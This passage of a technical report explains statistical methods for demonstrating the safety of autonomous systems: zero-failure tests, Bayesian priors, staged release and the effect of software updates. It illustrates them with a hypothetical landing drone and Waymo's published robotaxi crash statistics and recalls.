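| Virtual testing with recorded drives | Good | Medium | Poor | Poor |
| Scenario-based testing | Medium to good | Medium | Medium | Poor to good |

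The automatic braking example used the first method when it allowed for unintended braking that hurts nobody. Splitting a hazard goes a step further back and looks at what has to happen before the system misbehaves:

rate of hazardous behaviour = rate of triggers × P(hazardous behaviour, given a trigger)

Suppose the drone can fail only after a false ground reading, and its software rejects nearly all of them. In 500 landings the company records 12 false readings, so at 97.5% confidence they occur in fewer than 4.2% of landings. It then replays 183 recorded false readings through the software, which rejects them all, so at 97.5% confidence the software accepts fewer than 2%. Multiplying the two limits gives a failure probability below 0.084%. The combined confidence is 95%, because each estimate has a 2.5% chance of being wrong. The company has met its threshold with 500 landings and 183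 replays instead of 2,995 landings.

The saving disappears if the drone can fail in other ways. The replayed readings must also resemble those the current drone will receive. Betschinske and colleagues note that recordings from an older vehicle may not meet this condition, and that there is no established way to correct for the difference.

Extreme value analysis estimates the rate of collisions from near misses. Suppose 1% of the drone's landings come within 50 centimetres of an obstacle, and in those landings the clearance is 10 centimetres short of 50 on average. If the shortfalls follow an exponential distribution, a common model for extremes, the chance of a collision is 0.01 × e⁻⁵, or about 1 in 15,000. If the average shortfall is 15 centimetres, the chance is about 1 in 2,800. Studies of ordinary driving have used this approach to predict collision rates consistent with traffic statistics,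 from far less driving than a zero-failure test needs. But the estimate depends on how the analyst measures closeness and how the distribution continues beyond the data. Like falsification, the method would miss the crashes caused by false lidar readings.

Lowering the required confidence is the easiest method but the hardest to defend. The example in ISO 21448 uses only 67%. The drone would then need 1,109 landings without a failure, but a drone whose failure rate was exactly at the threshold would pass a third of the time. Choosing difficult routes requires a correction like the one in importance sampling, and Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had applied it to road tests.

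Replaying recorded drives can take the place of a new road test when only the software changes. When engineers move or replace a sensor, the old recordings no longer show what the vehicle would have perceived. One company announced in 2021 that it could convert old recordings to match a new sensor setup, but it published no details. Scenario-based testing weights the failure rate in each type of situation by that situation's share of real driving, as in the earlier example of gusts and rain, but there is no agreement in the literature on how much coverage is enough.

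Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of these methods can fully replace field testing, and none is both widely accepted and fully developed. Several can be combined. They think research on splitting hazards and extreme values is particularly valuable, because engineers can also learn from both methods how failures begin.

### The dispute over priors

The ratings for Bayesian statistics range from poor to good because so much depends on where the prior comes from. Betschinske and colleagues accept that a prior can include expert knowledge and the record of earlier vehicles. However, they object that there is no standard method for turning such knowledge into numbers, and that a small change in software can make an earlier record misleading. Until a standard method exists, they recommend a prior that treats every failure rate as equally plausible.

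Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) had earlier argued, in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, that knowledge of the design can support a prior. Many self-driving cars have a comparatively simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without machine learning, and engineers can verify it by conventional methods. A starting value for θ could be the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that proved free of dangerous faults after long use. The assessor would then reduce it to allow for doubts about those data.

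They reject a popular kind of evidence, a decline in how often human safety drivers have to take over from self-driving cars. As a car improves, its driver may trust it more and pay less attention, so fewer takeovers can mean the driver is missing dangers. Judging safety by this rate would also give companies a reason to discourage takeovers. They consider forecasts of the trend useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe.

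Most of the final confidence can come from the prior, even when the prior is well supported. Reaching 95% confidence that the drone is acceptable requires odds of 19 to 1. A prior confidence of 90% already gives odds of 9 to 1, so the 830 clean landings only have to roughly double them. If the right prior confidence was 50%, the same landings would leave the assessor 68% confident.

Choosing a uniform prior does not avoid the problem. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) measured how much the shape of the uniform prior contributes to a prediction. Under the full uniform prior, 4,602 clean demands give an 82% chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior assigns to three ranges of failure probability: below 1 in a million, from there to 1 in 10,000,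 and above 1 in 10,000. When they assumed the worst case within each range, the same prediction required 51,882 clean demands. Their other examples with no failures varied the prediction and the middle boundary, and required between about 39,000 and 49,000 clean demands.

The elevenfold difference comes entirely from the uniform prior's assumption about how probability is spread within each range, which no evidence about the software supports. After one failure, the requirement is 9,681 demands under the uniform prior and 56,634 under the conservative one. If the middle range were less demanding, ending at 1 in 1,000 for example, a single failure would make the required 82% unreachable. Salako and Muhammad respond that the method can only be as favourable as the assessor's evidence allows.

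Conservative Bayesian inference therefore still depends on the prior, but it limits the disagreement to a few figures that others can challenge. If an authority thinks 50% is more accurate than the company's 90%, the company needs 3,270 failure-free landings for 95% confidence, more than if it had claimed no prior knowledge and run the ordinary zero-failure test.

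## Releasing the system in stages and reading its record

The company can find out how its drone copes with real gardens only by landing in them, which exposes the people there to risk before there is evidence of how safe the drone is. Developers usually start with limited operation and expand it as long as nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast operation can expand. They call the process confidence bootstrapping, because a little confidence justifies a little operation, and if that operation is safe, it increases confidence and justifies further operation.

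### How far a clean record reaches

Their method predicts whether the next stretch of operation will be free of accidents. The assessor needs one prior figure, the confidence P that the design has no fault that could ever cause an accident. If there is such a fault, let q be the chance of an accident on each demand. After T demands without an accident, the probability that the next kT will also be free of accidents is

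[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^((1 + k)T)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T]

The assessor does not know q, so they use the value that gives the lowest result, as in other conservative Bayesian inference. This worst value is neither very high nor very low, because a fault that often causes accidents would probably have appeared already, and a very rare one will probably stay hidden during the next stage. The result depends on k and P but not on T, so an assessor with P = 92% who wants 95% confidence can always allow about five times as much operation in the next stage as the system has already completed safely.

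Suppose the drone company wants 95% confidence that nobody will be injured in the next stage, and has 92% prior confidence that no design fault can injure anyone. It begins with 500 landings in closed test gardens. If these go well, it can make 2,500 for customers, then 15,000, 90,000 and 540,000, which brings the total to 648,000. A fleet making 3,000 landings a day would take about six months to complete the last stage.

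If the company starts with less confidence, it has to take smaller steps. The first two columns of the table come from Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's figures for 95% confidence.

| Prior confidence that no such fault exists | Size of each stage, compared with all landings so far | Stages from 500 to 648,000 landings | Highest chance of an accident over all stages, judged at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
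| 92% | 5 times | 4 | 8% |
| 82% | Equal | 11 | 18% |
| 72% | Half | 18 | 28% |
| 50% | One fifth | 40 | 50% |
| 7% | One twenty-fifth | 183 | 93% |

The last column shows a weakness of the method. The 5% limit applies to each stage separately, so the total risk can become large. A company with 50% confidence can justify each of its 40 steps and still have an even chance of injuring somebody over the whole programme. The people under the flight path have not agreed to that risk, so a regulator should assess it as well as the risk of the next stage.

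The 92% also needs justification. At the company's threshold of 1 failure in 1,000 landings, about 1 landing in 100,000 would injure someone, or about six injuries in 648,000 landings. The schedule therefore requires believing that the drone is far safer than its threshold. Bishop and colleagues think that confidence that a system has no dangerous faults is plausible for a simple, well-verified safety subsystem in a controlled environment such as a mine, but not for a car on public roads. They also point out that the control system of the first Ariane 5 was certain to destroy the rocket, even though it was expensive to develop.

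For such cars they suggest starting from confidence in a very low accident rate rather than a rate of zero. In their example, an assessor is 80% confident that a car has no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence in each stage. Each stage can then involve up to three times as much driving as all the earlier stages combined. One car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. Those 13 vehicle-months justify another 39, or just over four months for the nine cars. The approximation holds for about the first 100 vehicle-months, or a million kilometres in all. After that, the accidents expected from even a satisfactory car begin to matter.

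A growing fleet also uses up its allowance faster. If the company adds drones at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. Reaching six times the first year's operation then takes only √6, or 2.45, times as long, so a safe first year covers the next year and five months instead of the next five years. In one of Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini's examples, five vehicles run safely for two years, which would cover the same five for another ten years. If the factory then starts delivering ten more each month, the period covered falls to ten months. If it delivers only three a month for the first year, the period stays above 15 months.

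### What the largest driverless fleet has shown

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has expanded roughly this way and publishes its results. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles through the end of March, so the fleet added about 4 million miles a week in the second quarter.

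Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are derived from its published differences and percentages, and the upper bounds are calculated using the Poisson distribution.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's rate per million miles | 95% upper bound on that rate | Human rate per million miles |
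|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The claim about injury crashes is firm. Even at the upper bound, Waymo's rate is a fifth of the human rate, so the difference would disappear only if the human rate were overestimated nearly five times over.

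Waymo publishes no separate count of fatal crashes and says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance, and an equally safe fleet would have a 5% chance of having none. Waymo's "serious injury or death" category contains three crashes, so at most three were fatal, though police reports that Waymo has not yet obtained could add to that number.

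| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Total miles needed to bring the bound down to 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

The human benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is rough. It includes motorways and country roads, and it counts deaths, whereas Waymo counts the crashes that its vehicles are in. A fatal collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles, so the human rate of involvement is higher. American crashes of all kinds involve 1.8 vehicles on average. If that were also true of fatal crashes, and each caused one death, the human rate would be about 1.96 per 100 million miles. A fleet would then pass the test with one fatal crash but fail with two, so the claim is still unsettled.

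Waymo's researchers also gathered evidence about deaths by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulating them with Waymo's software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but it covers only the kinds of crash that human drivers have, and a driverless car may also kill people in ways that no human driver would.

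### Is the comparison with human drivers fair?

The human figures exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison. None of the five areas has much snow. Within each area, Waymo weights the human rate by where its cars drive, because crowded districts have more crashes. It cannot adjust for time of day because the public mileage data are annual averages.

These choices matter because human crash rates vary much more between areas than Waymo's. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five areas, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The difference between the reported reductions, 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, is therefore due more to the human benchmark than to any difference in how the cars drive.

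Crash reporting also differs. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires driverless operators to report even minor contact, whereas human drivers leave about 32% of injury crashes unreported. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers.

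Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report of a crash in Miami Beach in July 2026. Another car made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, who was seriously injured and whose bicycle then struck a stationary Waymo. In August a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Excluding such cases would require judging fault in every Waymo crash and in thousands of human crashes. Including them is the safer rule for a comparison, but there are so few deaths that one case like the one in Dallas could change the result.

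However, the rule leaves out crashes that a Waymo car may have helped to cause without contact, because police data do not list vehicles that made no contact. If a robotaxi stops abruptly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the comparison omits the crash.

Critics have a stronger point about harm that doesn't involve a crash. The article *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* describes a driverless Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Such delays rarely appear in the reports to NHTSA, so they don't affect the crash rates.

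The results need to be read with care because Waymo's own staff chose the methods. But the methods have been published in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the crash list and mileage and repeat the calculation. An earlier peer-reviewed comparison over 56.7 million miles found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used liability claims, which depend partly on who was at fault. Over 25 million miles, it found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent-model cars.

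Even combined, the known objections would change the result for injury crashes on city streets by far less than the factor of five needed to overturn it. However, the benchmark is the average driver, so the result does not establish whether the system meets the "competent and careful" standard in European and UN rules. Testing that would require mileage data for sober, attentive drivers, which nobody has.

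Waymo also argues that its service would raise the total number of crashes only if it increased traffic by more than 80%. This understates its case, because with an injury-crash rate 82% lower than that of human drivers, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

Outsiders can say much less about other operators. David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, has praised Waymo's openness and hopes other companies will copy it. For a newer service such as Amazon's Zoox in Las Vegas, outsiders can't calculate a crash rate from crash reports alone. They also need to know how many driverless miles the cars have covered and where. Even then, a company with a million miles and no injury crashes could claim only that its rate is below 3 per million miles. That limit would be lower than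 the average benchmark for Waymo's areas, but not lower than the benchmark for Phoenix.

### What a software update does to the record

Many versions of Waymo's software drove its 271.3 million miles, which the company pools to get enough data. The calculations in earlier sections assume a constant failure probability, so on a strict view any change to the system restarts the count.

Suppose each version of Waymo's software drove 16 million miles over four weeks of use. At the fleet's current rate, it would have about 11 injury crashes, compared with 60 for human drivers, so one version's record could support the claim about injuries. But 16 million miles without a death would put the upper bound on the death rate at 19 per 100 million miles, about 17 times the human rate. Under the strict view, a frequently updated fleet could never show that it causes fewer deaths than human drivers.

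Pooling the results from every version is too lenient, because years of good results could mask a bad update. Zhao and colleagues suggest that pooling is a fair approximation when a simple safety subsystem prevents most accidents and stays unchanged. The overall accident rate may then change little when the developers retrain the rest of the system.

In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) have the assessor state a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one, whatever the old one's failure probability is. As the old version's failure-free record grows, the lowest possible confidence in the new version approaches the value that the earlier formula for conservative Bayesian inference gives with φ in place of the prior confidence θ. Even a very long record for the old version can therefore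 only replace one prior belief, θ, with another, φ.

For the drone, an assessor who is 75% confident that a new version meets the target of 1 in 10,000 needs 2,050 clean landings to reach 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000. If the same assessor is also 90% confident that the update did no harm (φ = 90%), a long enough record for the old version cuts this to 830. With φ at 95%, the new version would need no landings, so the number required depends mostly on how high a φ the company can justify.

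The words "whatever the old one's failure probability is" are essential. That assumption is justified for an update that only adds an independent monitor able to stop the drone, because the new version can then fail only where the old one would have failed too. It is not justified for a retrained neural network, which may fix some failures and introduce others. If the assessor knows only that systems built by the new method are usually at least as safe as those built by the old one, an exceptionally good record for the old system makes its safety harder for the new one to match. In one example from Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues, confidence in the new system began to fall once the old one had handled about 500 million demands without a failure.

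The same approach can handle a change in operating conditions. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven safely through the winter and will now drive in summer, when dangerous conditions make up 9% of situations instead of 14%. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. In their calculation, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count for only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. They leave software updates to later work. In *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) extend the reasoning to systems that may have no faults, and find that the old record helps most while the new version has little operating experience.

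A company could estimate φ from its history of updates. If none of its last 20 comparable updates made the drone less safe, the zero-failure formula gives a lower bound on φ of only 86% at 95% confidence. A lower bound of 95% at the same confidence would require 59 such updates.

### Faults that appeared after millions of miles

Waymo's recent recalls show why φ should not be close to 100% by default. In December 2025 the company recalled its software because robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses with their lights flashing. It said it had finished installing the correction on 17 November. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the correction had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator said most of the reported incidents had happened after the correction. The update had not removed the fault, but because the fleet was growing,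 this does not prove that each car had become more likely to pass a bus.

A second fault followed a similar course. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports. It was the company's fourth recall in 28 months, according to WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026). In November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the robotaxis from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the department acted because three cars had entered closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and another had tried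 to get past a police car that was slowing traffic.

Days later Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, although another report gives 3,871. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries.

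The crash statistics could not have revealed either fault, because they exclude freeways and do not record a vehicle that passes a school bus without hitting a child. The faults do not refute the statistics, since a fleet can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still break a rule that most human drivers obey. But the faults do show that a low crash rate on city streets is weak evidence of safety on a new kind of road.

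### How the first failure changes the estimate

A large fleet will eventually have a serious accident, even if it is as safe as its developers intended. A system that meets a requirement of one accident in 100 million kilometres has a 10% chance of an accident within about the first 10 million kilometres and a 50% chance within 70 million. How much an assessor should revise their view after the accident depends on what they had claimed.

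If the drone injures someone for the first time on landing 648,000, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate rises from 1 in 216,000 landings to 1 in 137,000, an increase of a little over half. The average rate estimated from a uniform prior doubles. The simple form of confidence bootstrapping no longer works at all, because it relied on the belief that the drone might never injure anyone, which is now false. Bishop and colleagues accept this for the early stages, when an accident is alarming because it should be so unlikely. A car that should have one accident in 100 million kilometres has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having one in the first 100,000. For a mature fleet, they consider the method inadequate and recommend ordinary statistics once there are enough accidents to count.

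After a failure, enough clean decisions can restore the earlier level of confidence in a low failure rate. If the log omits the type of error, the number required for Salako and Muhammad's safety monitor levels off at 1/ε − 1, where ε is the developers' target error rate. That is 9,999 clean decisions for a target of 1 in 10,000 and about 10 billion for a target of 1 in 10 billion.

These figures are for a system that stays unchanged, but developers will nearly always change the system after a serious accident. The assessor then has to account for both the accident and an update whose effect nobody has measured. The school-bus recall shows why it is risky to assume that the repair worked.

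### What to record, and when to stop expanding

The drone company therefore needs more than a list of injuries. For every stage it should record:

- the number of landings by software version, place and weather, because failures without exposure give no rate;
- every violation of the safety property, including those that hurt nobody and those that only customers, police or neighbours noticed;
- every occasion on which a remote operator helped the drone, since that help may have prevented a failure;
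- the sensor data from before each event;
- each repair, and any later event of the kind it was meant to prevent.

Continuous recording on this scale is practical. Salako and Muhammad cite an American trial of connected vehicles in 2012 and 2013 that logged vehicle data ten times a second with matching video, which analysts later used to separate correct warnings from false and missed ones. The company should not rely on the drone's software to assess its own performance.

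It should also decide in advance what will halt the expansion. Suppose a good drone fails in 1 landing in 10,000. A fleet making 3,000 landings a day would then have about two failed landings a week, and would have six or more in only one week in 50. A fleet at the threshold of 1 in 1,000 would average 21 and almost never have fewer than six. Six failures in a week is therefore a sensible limit, at the cost of about one false alarm a year. Other findings should halt expansion without any count:

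- an injury during a stage that the company justified by claiming that the design could not injure anyone;
- a repeat of a failure that an update was supposed to have removed;
- the same violation by several drones on separate occasions, which points to a shared fault;
- conditions outside those in which the record accumulated, such as a windier region or a new type of garden;
- a gap in the log large enough to hide a failure.

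A halt can be limited to the conditions in which failures occurred, so the fleet can keep operating elsewhere. California, for example, barred Waymo from freeways, where the violations had occurred. If the drone company finds that its failures come from strong gusts, it can stop landing in strong gusts and keep flying on calm days. Landings on calm days will not be evidence that it has solved the problem with gusts.
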